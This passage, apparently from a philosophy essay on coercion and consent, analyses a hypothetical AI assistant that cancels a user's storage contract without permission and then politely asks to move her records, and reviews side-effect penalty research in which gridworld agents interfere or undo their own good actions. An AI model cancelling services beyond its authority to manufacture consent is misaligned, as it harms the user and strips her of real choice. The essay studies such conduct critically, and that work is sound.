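Alexander pointed out that Zimmerman did not apply his own conditions as stated. The castaway would much rather have the deed to B's factory than work there, and B would certainly stop him from seizing it, yet Zimmerman says that B does not coerce him. Zimmerman's account therefore needs a way to distinguish preventing someone from having a thing from merely not providing it.

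Alexander considered three ways to draw the line. A distinction between acts and omissions gives the wrong result, because B acts when he keeps the man out of his safe. A distinction based on property rights would imply that B does not coerce the man, but it makes coercion depend on rights, which Zimmerman had wanted to avoid. That left a counterfactual test, under which X prevents Y from having something if Y would have had it in a world without X. Without the kidnapper, the man would still be on the mainland, where the jobs are better, whereas without B he would still be on the beach and B's factory would not exist.

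Land and other natural resources are a problem for this test. If B had never existed, the man might have had B's land, so B prevents him from having it. If the man owned the land instead, he would be preventing B from having it. Under this test, whichever of them owned the land would be coercing the other when he offered him work. Alexander concluded that arguments about capitalism should be about whether it distributes property justly, and that asking whether wage offers are coercive does not settle them.

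In the first of two replies, Zimmerman argued that what matters is how much a person can expect to gain by trying to reach the alternative. Someone who tries to acquire all of society's wealth will almost certainly fail, and the better the offer he has received, the less likely he is to prefer trying.

The second reply narrowed the prevention condition. Zimmerman separated refusing to give someone a resource, stopping him from taking it, and stopping him from producing or obtaining it on his own. He counted only the last as prevention, so B may lock his safe but may not smash the boat. Zimmerman accepted Alexander's counterfactual test as a rough guide, with two qualifications. The first is that, for monopolies, we have to look at how the owner acquired the resource before he made the offer. This separates the man who cornered the penicillin from the man who was left with the last of it.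 The second concerns an owner who is about to sell a factory he built, but refuses when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it as a cooperative, because he does not want workers to have an escape from wage labour. Without him there would have been no factory, but Zimmerman still counted the refusal as prevention, because the owner would have sold it in the normal course of events.

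### When the agent removes something the person already had

The objection is strongest against alternatives that the recipient never had. The woman had a better storage service, worth 10 to her, until the assistant cancelled it, so we do not have to search a large set of possible arrangements or decide whether redistributing wealth is feasible. She is also not asking the assistant to give her something of its own. By Alexander's counterfactual test, the assistant prevented her from having the contract if she would still have had it in a world without the assistant.

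Her case does expose a different problem, with the timing of the feasibility condition. Zimmerman's 1981 conditions require the better alternative to be feasible "when the offer is made", but by then the assistant has cancelled the contract and the woman cannot get the old terms back. Zimmerman's reply about prospects makes this problem worse, because trying to recover the contract would gain her nothing. Read literally, his account treats an offer as less coercive the more thoroughly the agent has destroyed the alternative.

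Zimmerman cannot have meant this, since the life-jacket is also out of reach once Q is in the water. Elsewhere in the article he explains prevention by asking what the person would have enjoyed "but for the obstacles P erects". If we apply the same question to feasibility, we ask what was feasible before the obstacle. The cancelled contract then counts, but only because we have moved the comparison back to before the request.

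The counterfactual test has another weakness when the agent had earlier helped the person. Suppose the assistant had originally found the woman her old contract, and that without any assistant she would have had storage worth 4.

| What we remove from the history | What she would have had | Loss if she refuses now |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant altogether | 4 | 1 |
| Only the cancellation | 10 | 7 |

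A test that removes the assistant treats 6 out of 10 of the contract's value as a gift that the assistant could take back. The never-acted baseline has the same effect, because it removes the assistant's earlier help along with the cancellation. Zimmerman's qualification about the factory sale favours the larger figure, since the contract would have continued in the normal course of events. But this relies again on the idea of a normal course of events, which caused much difficulty in the slave case.

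An editor of the journal gave Zimmerman a pair of cases that test whether it matters if the person who created the need had a right to do so. In both, Q needs a car to earn a living. In the first, P steals Q's car and offers to return it if Q performs a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, Q had stolen the car from P many years before, and P takes it back and makes the same offer. The first offer is plainly coercive. Zimmerman was unsure about the second, though his theory treats the two alike, because P removes the car in both and only P's right to do so differs. He suggested that if the theory gives the best explanation of why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up a few intuitions. On his theory, the assistant's request in the records example could be coercive even if the woman had authorised the assistant to end her contracts. Wertheimer's test would not allow that result,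 because it starts from what she is entitled to.

### Whether the wrong is in the offer or before it

Some philosophers accept Zimmerman's account of the kidnapper but still deny that the job offer coerces anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this disagreement may be more verbal than substantive. On this reading, the employer coerces the man by keeping him from a better bargaining position, for example by destroying his boats, and the later offer exploits the resulting advantage. We can then keep the usual view that only threats coerce, and add that people sometimes use coercion to improve their position before they bargain.

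*Toward A Theory of Coercion* (Gorr, 1986) gives an example in which the two are harder to separate. Q pays P $5,000 for an important service that P will provide later. When the time comes, P refuses to provide it unless Q pays another $5,000, and Q reluctantly does. Gorr denied that enticing offers can coerce, and P appears to threaten only to do nothing, yet Q has surely been coerced. Gorr argues that by making the original agreement, P started a sequence of events that would leave Q with neither the money nor the service unless P acted. Because of what P did before, a statement that P will do nothing can therefore be a threat. The cancellation also started a sequence of events that leaves the woman worse off unless the assistant steps in, so by Gorr's reasoning the assistant's request may be a threat after all.

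For consent, it matters a great deal whether the coercion lies in the offer or in the act before it. In a debate about capitalism this may not matter much, because the employer has done wrong either way. If the offer coerced the woman seriously enough to invalidate her consent, the assistant still lacks permission to move her records, and moving them wrongs her again. If the only wrong was the cancellation, her consent is valid, so the assistant may move the records but owes her a remedy for ending the contract. She ends up with 6 where she would have had 10, so full compensation would be worth 4 to her.

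These readings also give an agent different incentives. Suppose the assistant, or the company behind it, gains 5 from the move. If her yes is valid and compensation costs 4, cancelling first still leaves a profit of 1. If her yes is void, the assistant gains nothing it may use by cancelling. A rule that treats her consent as valid needs a separate prohibition on the cancellation, or a penalty larger than the loss. A rule that treats it as void can be applied when the assistant asks, but this requires a record of what the assistant did earlier, because the wording of the request will not reveal it.

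Voiding her approval would also leave the woman worse off. With the contract gone, a rule that simply blocked the move would leave her with the 3 from refusing instead of the 6 from moving, which she would prefer. Likewise, cancelling the kidnapped man's job and doing nothing else would leave him to starve. A owes him food and a passage home, with no conditions attached. In the same way, the assistant has a duty to restore the contract, or provide something just as good, before it asks again. Where that is impossible, someone other than the assistant might have to decide with her what happens to the records.

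### Feinberg on control and the validity of consent

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) wrote about cases where one person extracts another's agreement to something harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he required the coercer to have intervened in the victim's options and gained control of the relevant "option-switches". The coercer must be able to make it impossible for the victim to refuse and still escape the unwelcome consequence. The assistant did this by cancelling the contract, which made it impossible to refuse the move and still keep good storage.

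Feinberg nevertheless applied the word "coercive" more widely than Zimmerman. One of his examples is the millionaire and the mother of the sick child. The millionaire did not cause the illness or set the price of the operation, so Feinberg called him "an opportunist, not an arranger". But the millionaire means to force her choice, and he leaves her to choose between two evils, so Feinberg concluded that the proposal is a coercive offer even though it gives her an option she did not have before.

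He applied the same distinction about control to the validity of consent. As Tretyakov quotes him, coercion that both creates and exploits a vulnerability typically reduces voluntariness so much that consent is invalid. An offer that exploits an existing vulnerability also reduces voluntariness, but usually not enough to invalidate consent. This is the most direct answer any of these philosophers gives to the question about the assistant. It makes the origin of the vulnerability relevant to whether consent is valid, whatever we call the offer.

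In one of Zimmerman's examples, P throws Q into the water and then offers to save him if he promises P his life savings. In another, P happens to come by while Q is drowning and offers the same terms. Zimmerman says only the first offer is coercive, but he thinks the promise is probably void in both cases because the terms are so exploitative. If he is right, whether P created the need doesn't affect whether the promise is valid.

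This pair of cases is a poor test, though, because an outrageous price could invalidate both promises by itself. An example from David Hume, whom Guzmán and Munger (2020) quote, avoids that problem. A dangerously wounded man promises a surgeon a "competent sum" to cure him, and Hume thought the man was certainly bound to pay. If the surgeon had stabbed him, it would be hard to believe that he still owed the money, even for the same treatment at the same fee. So creating the need does seem to change whether an agreement binds, even when the terms are fair. The records example resembles the stabbing version more than the drowning cases, since nothing in it suggests that the new service is overpriced. Zimmerman's later view would make the records offer harder to condemn, because he came to think that less exploitative offers are less coercive.

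### McGregor on bargaining power

Joan McGregor rejected the idea that the origin of the weakness decides the matter, because comparing people with a baseline ignores the power one party has over the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her account has at least two conditions for the power to coerce. The weaker party must depend on the stronger, for instance because there is nobody else to deal with, and the stronger must have influence over whether the weaker suffers a significant evil, such as losing life, health or security. A stronger party who takes advantage of this power coerces the weaker party as well as exploiting them. Her dissertation, *A Critical Analysis of "Coercion" and its Application to Contract Law*, applies the idea to the legal doctrines of duress and unconscionability.

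On this account, the owner who finds a castaway can coerce him as much as the kidnapper can, if the castaway has no one else to turn to. Zimmerman lends this view some support by admitting that the two victims are equally unfree. In 1983 he also admitted that he had concentrated too much on coercive agents, and that circumstances might force people to accept wage offers even if no person forced them.

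McGregor's approach would help with a gap in any rule about created needs. Suppose one AI agent cancels the woman's contract and a second, which knew nothing of the plan, asks to move her records. The second agent is in B's position, so its request is not coercive by Zimmerman's test. A company could exploit this by dividing the work between agents. Zimmerman allowed that someone might prevent an alternative "with the cooperation of others", which would cover agents that coordinate, but that phrase would be difficult to apply where each agent only did its own task. A rule based on bargaining power would not require anyone to establish who cancelled the contract.

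But such a rule would also fail to cover the original records example, because poorer storage is not a significant evil and the woman can find it without the assistant's help. In the version where she urgently needs the records for treatment, McGregor's conditions would hold if only the assistant could move them in time. That would be true whether the assistant had cancelled the contract or the provider had gone bankrupt. The answer would then depend on whether the assistant took advantage of her need, which it would do by demanding unrelated access to her accounts but not by simply helping her.

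### Choices that earlier coercion has closed off

Nozick left open how far the effects of coercion extend. If P coerces Q into doing something that Q can do in only two ways, and Q picks one, has P coerced him into that one? The kidnapped man might choose A's night shift over the day shift because it pays slightly more. He chooses freely between the shifts, but he would not be working either if A had not kidnapped him. Nozick also asked about acts that earlier coercion has put out of reach, perhaps so completely that the person no longer thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such cases make it hard to identify coercion with a definite list of acts that someone did or gave up.

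A consent rule would run into this problem soon after the move. The assistant might ask the woman to choose between two backup plans that the new service sells, and later to accept the service's revised terms. If the cancellation invalidates only her agreement to the move, the assistant can still get her valid consent to everything that follows from the move. If it invalidates every later agreement, the assistant could not get her valid consent even to correct a misspelled name in her records, which she would have approved under the old contract too.

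## Arguments about the arranger's conduct and the chooser's position

Applying any of these baselines to the records example requires first deciding what the woman was entitled to, what she could expect, or how far back to look. Several philosophers try to explain pressure without a baseline. Some examine the conduct of the person who applies the pressure, and others examine the position of the person who has to choose. Most had open threats in mind, so a polite request that follows a completed act is a hard case for their accounts.

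### The power to enforce a decision

Scott Anderson objects that Nozick and his successors treat the coercer like a natural disaster, considering how he sets the terms of the victim's choice and then ignoring him. He argues in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that we cannot understand threats without looking at the coercer's power. Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a victim who thought him rational would ignore the threat. Threats still work because the coercer is often so much stronger that he can easily punish a refusal, and few victims would risk relying on his restraint. He has usually built up this strength deliberately, as a robber does by acquiring a gun, carrying it and letting people know about it.

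The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Anderson's view of coercion as the use of an ability to enforce one's decisions about what someone else will or will not do. The coercer either creates a difference in power or draws on an existing one, and may use direct force as well as threats. Anderson's model is violence, but he extends the idea to economic power. The cancellation fits this description fairly well, since the assistant used its access to the woman's account to enforce a decision that she would leave the old service. The request is harder to classify, because the assistant has already done the harm and doesn't need her to believe a threat. If it has no further means of pressuring her, it exercises no further power by asking. So the coercion seems to lie in the cancellation, and Anderson's account leaves open how much her later agreement should count.

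The request can sound like a threat if the assistant still controls her email and bank account. Anderson discusses a man who makes a threat as a joke but has the power to carry it out. If his listener takes it seriously and complies, he bears responsibility, much like someone careless with a loaded weapon. An assistant that has just ended one contract without asking should likewise expect her to hear its next request as a warning about the others, however polite the wording.

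### Unwelcome consequences and wrongful proposals

In a passage Anderson quotes, Grant Lamond identifies a coercive threat by three features: the threatener proposes a consequence that is unwelcome to the other person, proposes it because it is unwelcome, and commits himself to it if she does not comply. The threatener's reason for choosing the consequence matters most. A polite request proposes nothing unwelcome, so we can condemn the assistant on Lamond's account only if we apply it to the cancellation. If the assistant cancelled the contract to make refusing worse, it chose the act because the woman would dislike the result. That is not true if it cancelled to save a fee, even though she suffers the same loss and then hears the same request.

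An intention to disadvantage someone is also very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has his social rival seated between two bores at a dinner party. This may be unkind, but it needs no special justification. Anderson adds that many trivial threats meet Lamond's conditions yet are merely rude. Lamond could limit the account to the loss of things people have a right to keep, but that would bring back the disputes about entitlement.

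*The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (Berman 2002) distinguishes whether a proposal is coercive from whether the person who gives in to it acted under coercion. On Berman's account, a threat is wrongful if it would be wrong to carry it out. The assistant has threatened nothing, but if the woman refuses, it will leave her with storage worth 3. That would normally be permissible if the old provider had gone bankrupt. If the assistant wrongly cancelled the contract, however, it owes her a remedy whether or not she agrees to move, and leaving her with 3 would be a further wrong. Berman's test can therefore apply to a polite request when the one asking has a duty to repair earlier damage.

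The test has exceptions in both directions. Blackmailers often threaten to reveal things they are free to reveal, and some people think a government may threaten nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out.

In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017), Stephen White looks for a wrong in the threat itself. He begins with Green, who tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry. Brown stays away. Green has not hurt him, so it is unclear what exactly she has done to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White answers that a threatener makes her victim responsible for whether she carries out the threat, a responsibility he often should not have to bear. This also explains what is wrong with threatening to harm oneself, which may violate nobody else's rights.

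An agent that acts before asking largely avoids White's objection. The woman cannot prevent a cancellation that has already happened, so the assistant has not made her responsible for it. The objection does apply if some of the harm is still to come. Suppose the old provider will delete her records on Friday because of the cancellation. When the assistant asks permission to move them, it leaves her responsible for averting a danger it created. If she hesitates, the loss will seem to result from her delay.

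### Subjection to another person's will

Among these accounts, the one that Garnett (2018) sets out in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* deals most directly with preparatory actions. He thinks that coercion is bad for a person because it subjects her to someone else's will. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, similarly objects that coercion subordinates its victim. According to Garnett, A can subject B to his will by arranging her options, and he does so when:

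1. B does something because she believes it is her only way to avoid an outcome worse than some threshold;
2. A has acted successfully to get her to do it, by helping to make that belief true or, if it is false, by giving it to her; and
3. A has some motive for this that does not also motivate B.

Garnett illustrates the second condition with an unsafe bridge. Someone who merely warns a traveller about the bridge does not subject her to his will, even though she changes her route. If he sabotaged the bridge beforehand to make her change her route, he does subject her to his will. The warning may be true, polite and worded the same way in both cases. To say he helped make the bridge unsafe, we still have to compare what happened with what would have happened without him, but we don't have to settle what the traveller was entitled to.

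The third condition exempts simple kindness. A friend who gives someone in agony a painkiller purely to relieve the pain shares the patient's aim. If the friend also wants to test a new drug and the patient doesn't share that aim, the patient is subject to a foreign will with regard to the test. The assistant is like the friend testing the drug, because it aims to complete a migration that means nothing to the woman.

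But the original records example fails the first condition. Garnett suggests a threshold close to what a person needs for the life she leads or has set out to lead, and second-rate storage probably leaves her above it. If she needed the records for medical treatment the next morning, she would fall below it, and the assistant would have subjected her to its will.

Garnett does not infer from this that her consent would be void. He distinguishes coercion as something bad in a person's life from coercion as a wrong that can undo an agreement, and he accepts a rights-based test for the second. In one of his cases, a rich traveller pays a customs official a $100 bribe not to illegally seize a necktie that would cost $110 to replace. The traveller could easily have refused, so he was never subject to the official's will. Yet he keeps a moral claim to his $100 because the official obtained it by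 threatening to violate his property rights. Likewise, the woman had a bearable way to refuse, but her agreement may still fail if the assistant violated her rights to get it.

### The position of the person choosing

Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it only because she has no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone coerced her. Garnett reports that Olsaretti judges what is acceptable by objective needs, so an offer to increase an already generous salary does not make the employee's acceptance involuntary. Because the person's reason for choosing also matters, a woman who had wanted the new service all along would move to it voluntarily even if every other provider had closed.

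Olsaretti's account treats the cancellation and the bankruptcy alike. If storage worth 3 is acceptable, the woman's yes is voluntary in both cases. If she urgently needs the records and nobody else can have them ready, her yes is involuntary in both. Neither the politeness of the request nor the assistant's earlier conduct makes a difference.

Olsaretti's account may describe the woman's predicament well, but it is a poor test of whether she has given permission, since it would also rule out consent to life-saving surgery. Garnett observes that we use the idea of voluntariness for several purposes, and that Olsaretti's main concern is when we may hold people liable for the consequences of their choices. Her account is more persuasive for that purpose. If the woman had nowhere else to put her records, it would be unfair to make her pay the new service's later price rises as though she had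 chosen it over other options, even if the assistant was allowed to move the records.

The chooser's position alone cannot settle whether consent is valid, as two versions of a case in Dougherty's *Why does duress undermine consent?* (2019) show. In the first, a customer who wants to enter the VIP area of a struggling club tells the owner that he will otherwise stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. The owner lets him in, and this consent is valid. In the second, the customer threatens instead to spread false rumours, which would also cost the club $1,000, and the owner's consent is invalid. The owner has the same amount to lose and the same control over the decision in both versions.

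Dougherty thinks that the asker's intentions cannot explain such differences either. A man who knows that he will lose control and smash someone's glasses unless she lets him pinch her might warn her out of concern for her. If she agrees to the pinch to save her glasses, her consent is invalid, although he was not trying to manipulate her. Dougherty proposes instead that consent is normally invalid if:

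1. the person gives it only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusing;
2. she has a legitimate complaint against his making the penalty depend on her refusal; and
3. the complaint concerns the way the penalty changes her incentives.

The last condition excludes unrelated grievances. If the customer had promised never to threaten the owner with anything, his threat to stay away would break the promise, but the owner's consent would still be valid.

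These conditions contain no minimum level of pressure. Dougherty requires only that the penalty moved the person to agree, and in *Consent Under Duress* (2024) he argues that minor duress can partially invalidate consent. Joseph Millum, by contrast, requires pressure that controls the decision. In *Consent Under Pressure* (2013), he gives the example of a robber whose only threat is to mock people who keep their money. We would expect the victim to resist, so handing over the money would be valid. In the records example, Millum's standard favours the assistant and Dougherty's favours the woman.

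Even so, Dougherty's principle does not quite fit her case, because she loses the old contract whichever answer she gives. Dougherty deliberately left aside offers that people accept because they are victims of wrongdoing, but he suggested asking whether the person would have a complaint against receiving the offer. The woman would have one, since the assistant created her need for the new service to get her to accept the offer. If the principle were extended in this way, an agent could not escape it by carrying out the harm before asking.

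### Pressure from a third party

Sometimes the person who needs consent did nothing to create the pressure to give it. In one of Millum's cases, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattoo artist has no particular wish to tattoo her and cannot stop the man. She explains the situation and asks the artist to go ahead, and the artist seems to do nothing wrong if he agrees.

Millum nevertheless holds that her consent is invalid, because the man took over a decision that only she had the authority to make. To support this, he describes a coercer who forces a woman to give $500 to someone who knows nothing about the threat. Once she is safe, she asks for the money back, and it seems clear that the recipient ought to return it, even though the money would be his if her consent had been valid.

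Millum argues that the tattoo artist may proceed because tattooing the customer is a reasonable joint decision. In such a decision, each party must take the other's interests as seriously as their own. He develops this view through a case in which a coercer will beat a woman unless she sells her bicycle for $100. The buyer needs a bicycle to get to work and cannot afford to give $100 away.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
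|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | He gives her $100 and she keeps the bicycle | She sells it | The beating |
| The buyer | She sells it | No deal, and the beating | He gives her $100 and she keeps the bicycle |

He may buy the bicycle because it would be too much to expect him to make the gift or her to take the beating. If he could easily spare the money, he would not be permitted to use her situation to get a bicycle, although he might still be permitted to walk away.

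Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it. Dougherty says that her consent is valid because she sincerely authorises the bystander to act for her in circumstances that the bystander does not control. But if the bully threatens to smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her, Dougherty says that her consent is invalid, because the request alone saves her glasses and she does not want the stranger to act on it.

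In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) asks why someone under threat can validly agree to hire a bodyguard but not to pay the person threatening him. He answers that people consent to one thing rather than another, and that the relevant alternative depends on who was entitled to what before the parties dealt with each other. Millum concedes that calling the consent in the tattoo case valid or invalid makes no difference to what the artist should do, which suggests that people use "valid" to answer more than one question.

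### The surgeon who caused the wound

A man stabs a woman and runs away. An innocent surgeon tells her she will die without an operation, and she agrees to it. The attack has left her no tolerable alternative, yet she can surely give valid consent. She sincerely wants the operation, and the surgeon has no power to undo the wound. Millum quotes a group of writers who compare pressure from a third party to the pain of appendicitis, for which the physician is not responsible.

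Now suppose the surgeon is the attacker. He stabbed his patient so that she would need an operation he wanted to perform, and nobody else can reach her in time. He tells her all this, makes no threat and asks whether he may operate, and she says yes.

Whether she has authorised him in Dougherty's sense depends on when the circumstances must be beyond his control. When he asks, he cannot undo the wound, and if she could direct his actions from then on, she would have him operate. But he could have chosen not to stab her. Dougherty faces a similar question about the man who warns that he will smash the glasses. The man cannot control his later violence when he gives the warning, but Dougherty counts it as under his control because he will be able to control it later. If later control counts, perhaps earlier control should too. One could reply that directing the man later would still save the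 glasses, whereas no instruction can undo the stabbing. So the principle leaves the same choice as the baselines did, between measuring from the moment he asks and from before the attack.

It helps to ask separately whether he may operate, what he may use her yes for, and whether it cancels the earlier wrong.

The surgeon may operate because the patient will die otherwise, and he has an especially strong duty to save her because he caused the wound. Her answer still matters, since he would have no right to operate on a competent patient who refused. By Millum's test, he would also have to step aside if she preferred another surgeon who was free.

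If a surgeon who arranged a patient's need for an operation is accused of operating against her wishes, he can truthfully reply that she asked for it, but he cannot use her consent to claim a fee or to argue that she chose to become his patient. In Dougherty's terms, consent normally answers a complaint, but the person who gave it can defeat that answer by showing that the other party wronged her in getting it. Millum's case of the $500 supports this conclusion. If even an innocent recipient has to return what a coercer forced someone to hand over, a surgeon who arranged the need can hardly keep what he gained from it.

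Her consent to the operation does not undo the wrong of the stabbing. Dougherty describes someone who kicks a stranger because a gunman will otherwise shoot him. The kick is justified, but the stranger still has a complaint, and the kicker owes him an apology and, if possible, compensation. The surgeon had no such justification for stabbing her. He also owes her compensation for the surgical scar and the weeks of recovery because, although she agreed to the operation, she would not have needed it if he had not stabbed her.

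The same questions also have separate answers in the records example. If the assistant cannot restore the contract or find her an equivalent, it may move the records, because that is what she now wants. It may not treat her approval as grounds for charging a commission or as evidence that she wanted to leave the old service, and it still owes her for the contract. Any delay would kill the patient in the surgery example, but records can usually wait, so the assistant has less excuse for moving them before it has tried to repair the damage. A log entry that reads only "approved" would omit the limits of her approval, what the assistant still owes her, and whether it tried to repair the damage first.

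### Side effects and disclosure

On Lamond's account, someone who closes off another person's options without meaning to does not coerce them. Garnett imagines a husband who lashes out when he doesn't get his way but is too self-absorbed to notice that his wife arranges her life around his wishes. Garnett does not call this coercion, because the husband does not set out to subject her to his will. He still thinks that she is subject to his will and that this is a serious loss of freedom.

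To judge whether consent is valid, it seems better to ask whether the person has a complaint than whether the agent had a plan. If the assistant cancelled the contract without authority, only to save a fee, the woman can still complain that it wrongly took away her best alternative. But if she told the assistant to close an old bank card, and neither of them could have known that the storage payments depended on it, she has no complaint when the contract lapses, and the case resembles the bankruptcy. The agent's purpose still affects how seriously it has wronged her. And even if the contract lapsed by accident, an assistant that discovers it could reopen the contract but asks her to approve the move instead is now deliberately keeping that option closed.

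Telling the chooser what happened does not by itself make her consent valid. Dougherty assumes throughout that the people in his cases know what will happen if they refuse, and he still finds their consent invalid in many cases. The man who warns about the glasses is honest and well-meaning. Similarly, Garnett's saboteur would still be more than an adviser if he admitted that he broke the bridge.

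Disclosure can also help in another way. On Dougherty's account, a sincere request expresses what someone wants given the options open to the other party, so the woman needs to know the assistant's options. Telling her what the assistant can still undo is therefore more useful than telling her who cancelled the contract. If it could recover the old terms by paying a penalty, she would probably ask it to do that. If the terms are gone for good, she at least learns that the assistant owes her something, and she may decide to have someone else move the records. She might also forgive the assistant and tell it to go ahead, but as long as she needs somewhere to put her records, she would be forgiving it under the same pressure that made her consent doubtful.

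## Formal models: measuring from the start or step by step

AI researchers ran into the choice of baseline while working on a different problem. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act so as to collect numerical rewards. Its designer usually rewards the task and leaves out everything else that matters. An agent that earns its reward for crossing a room quickly will walk straight through a vase, because nobody told it to avoid vases. One remedy is to subtract a general penalty for disturbing the environment, which saves the designer from listing every breakable object. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

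task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline state and β sets the price of deviating. They prefer a price to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty.

None of this research is about consent, and the agents in it never ask anyone's permission. Applying their baselines to threats and offers is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a penalty for side effects and a test for threats both compare what happened with some alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is used.

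The measure of deviation has to change, though. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, which averages over all possible states how much harder each has become for the agent to reach. A rival measure, attainable utility, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, and tracks how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. Both describe what the agent can do. The end of the woman's storage contract might barely register on either, since the assistant can put records almost anywhere. A consent test needs the value to the person who has to answer. It can measure her shortfall as

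max(value of the baseline − value of the refusal outcome, 0),

and a proposal is a threat when the shortfall is above zero. Relative reachability has the same form, in that it counts losses and ignores gains. Turner and colleagues count gains as well, because an agent that escapes being switched off gains ability and they wanted to discourage that. In a consent test, counting gains would make it suspicious to improve what someone gets by refusing.

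### The three baselines in one notation

Let S(t, k) be the state of the world at time t if the agent acts as it actually did for its first k steps and then does nothing. The actual state is S(t, t), and the three factual baselines are special cases.

| Baseline | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | S(0, 0) | The situation before the agent did anything |
| Never-acted | S(t, 0) | The situation now if the agent had done nothing from the start |
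| Stepwise | S(t, t − 1) | The situation now if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

In the records example, suppose the assistant begins at time 0, cancels the contract in its first step and makes its request in its second. The starting state S(0, 0) is worth 10 to the woman. So is S(2, 0), because the provider would have kept storing her records. S(2, 1), in which the assistant cancels but never asks, is worth 3. The outcome if she refuses is also worth 3, so the request is a threat by the first two baselines and an offer by the third. The first two agree here only because nothing apart from the assistant changed her situation.

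"Doing nothing" has two meanings in this literature. Krakovna and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed the idea in 2017, meant a world where nobody ever switches the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues themselves mean that the agent is running but always chooses an action with no effect. The two can differ when people rely on the agent, because someone without an assistant will do things for herself that she would leave to an idle one.

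### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline in its simplest form misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so comparing that state with the baseline shows no damage. By the time the vase falls off the end and breaks, the agent has taken other actions, so the baseline also includes the broken vase.

The usual correction is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would follow if the agent did nothing from a given state onwards. The agent runs one rollout from its current state and another from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later time, and give more weight to the near future. Their rollout value of a state is

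(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where V₀ is the value now, V₁ the value one step later and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the assistant gives notice on the storage contract, which then runs for only the current step and one more. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value after giving notice is 0.1 × (10 + 9) + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33. Without the notice it is 10. The rollouts therefore show a loss of 5.67 while her storage still works exactly as before.

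One step later, the assistant asks to move the records. The contract now has only the current step left to run, so the rollout value of her position is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The baseline value is also 3.7, because skipping the request would not withdraw the notice. The shortfall is therefore zero, and the request counts as an offer. Rollouts attribute the loss to the earlier step that caused it, so a rule that examines only the request misses it.

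Rollouts also have trouble with actions that make sense only in sequence. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing if the rollout assumes it does nothing after take-off. Likewise, if an assistant ends one contract to sign a better one a minute later, the rollout would leave the woman with neither. They suggest predicting what the agent will actually do next. This seems risky for consent, because an assistant could then count repairs it only intends to make.

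### What the agents did in gridworlds

Most of the evidence about these baselines comes from gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves one square at a time. The experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and the agents were tiny by today's standards. The experiments are useful because each environment isolates one incentive.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure for 10,000 episodes, and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. When they measured relative reachability or attainable utility from the starting state,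 the agent scored 0. It knocked the dish off the belt, which they call interference, because the world can never return to its starting state once someone has eaten the sushi. Under the never-acted and stepwise baselines, the agent scored close to 1, since the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

The Vase environment has a similar belt, but it carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the never-acted baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation. When the reachability measures also penalized reversible changes, the agent scored 0 because of offsetting: it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Offsetting disappeared when relative reachability penalized only irreversible losses, because taking the vase off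 then brought no penalty for the agent to undo. Every measure performed well with the starting-state and stepwise baselines.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five gridworlds, four of them taken from earlier work. Their method, which used the stepwise baseline they had introduced, achieved the best outcome in all five. When they replaced that baseline with the starting state, the agent intervened to stop a pallet moving towards a person. With the never-acted baseline, it rescued a vase from the belt and then put it back. An agent with no penalty did neither, so in both cases a penalty meant to make the agent safer had caused the bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in a later revision of their paper. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the attainable utility method also works in larger environments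 based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live and die by fixed rules.

Both kinds of behaviour have counterparts in consent. Interference can arise under a rule that voids any approval obtained by a threat and identifies threats by comparison with the starting state. If the storage provider announces that it is closing, every later request about the records counts as a threat, because refusing will leave the woman below 10 whatever the assistant does. An assistant that seeks valid approvals then has a reason to interfere by keeping the provider in business against its owner's wishes, or by stopping the woman from ending the contract herself. The counterpart of offsetting is a threat to withdraw earlier help. The never-acted baseline classifies this threat as an offer because that baseline leaves the earlier help out of the history.

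An agent that faces a badly measured penalty can still accept it and complete a valuable task, but a consent rule is normally a ban. If that rule used the starting-state baseline, the assistant could never get valid permission to rescue the records from a bankrupt provider.

### When doing nothing does damage

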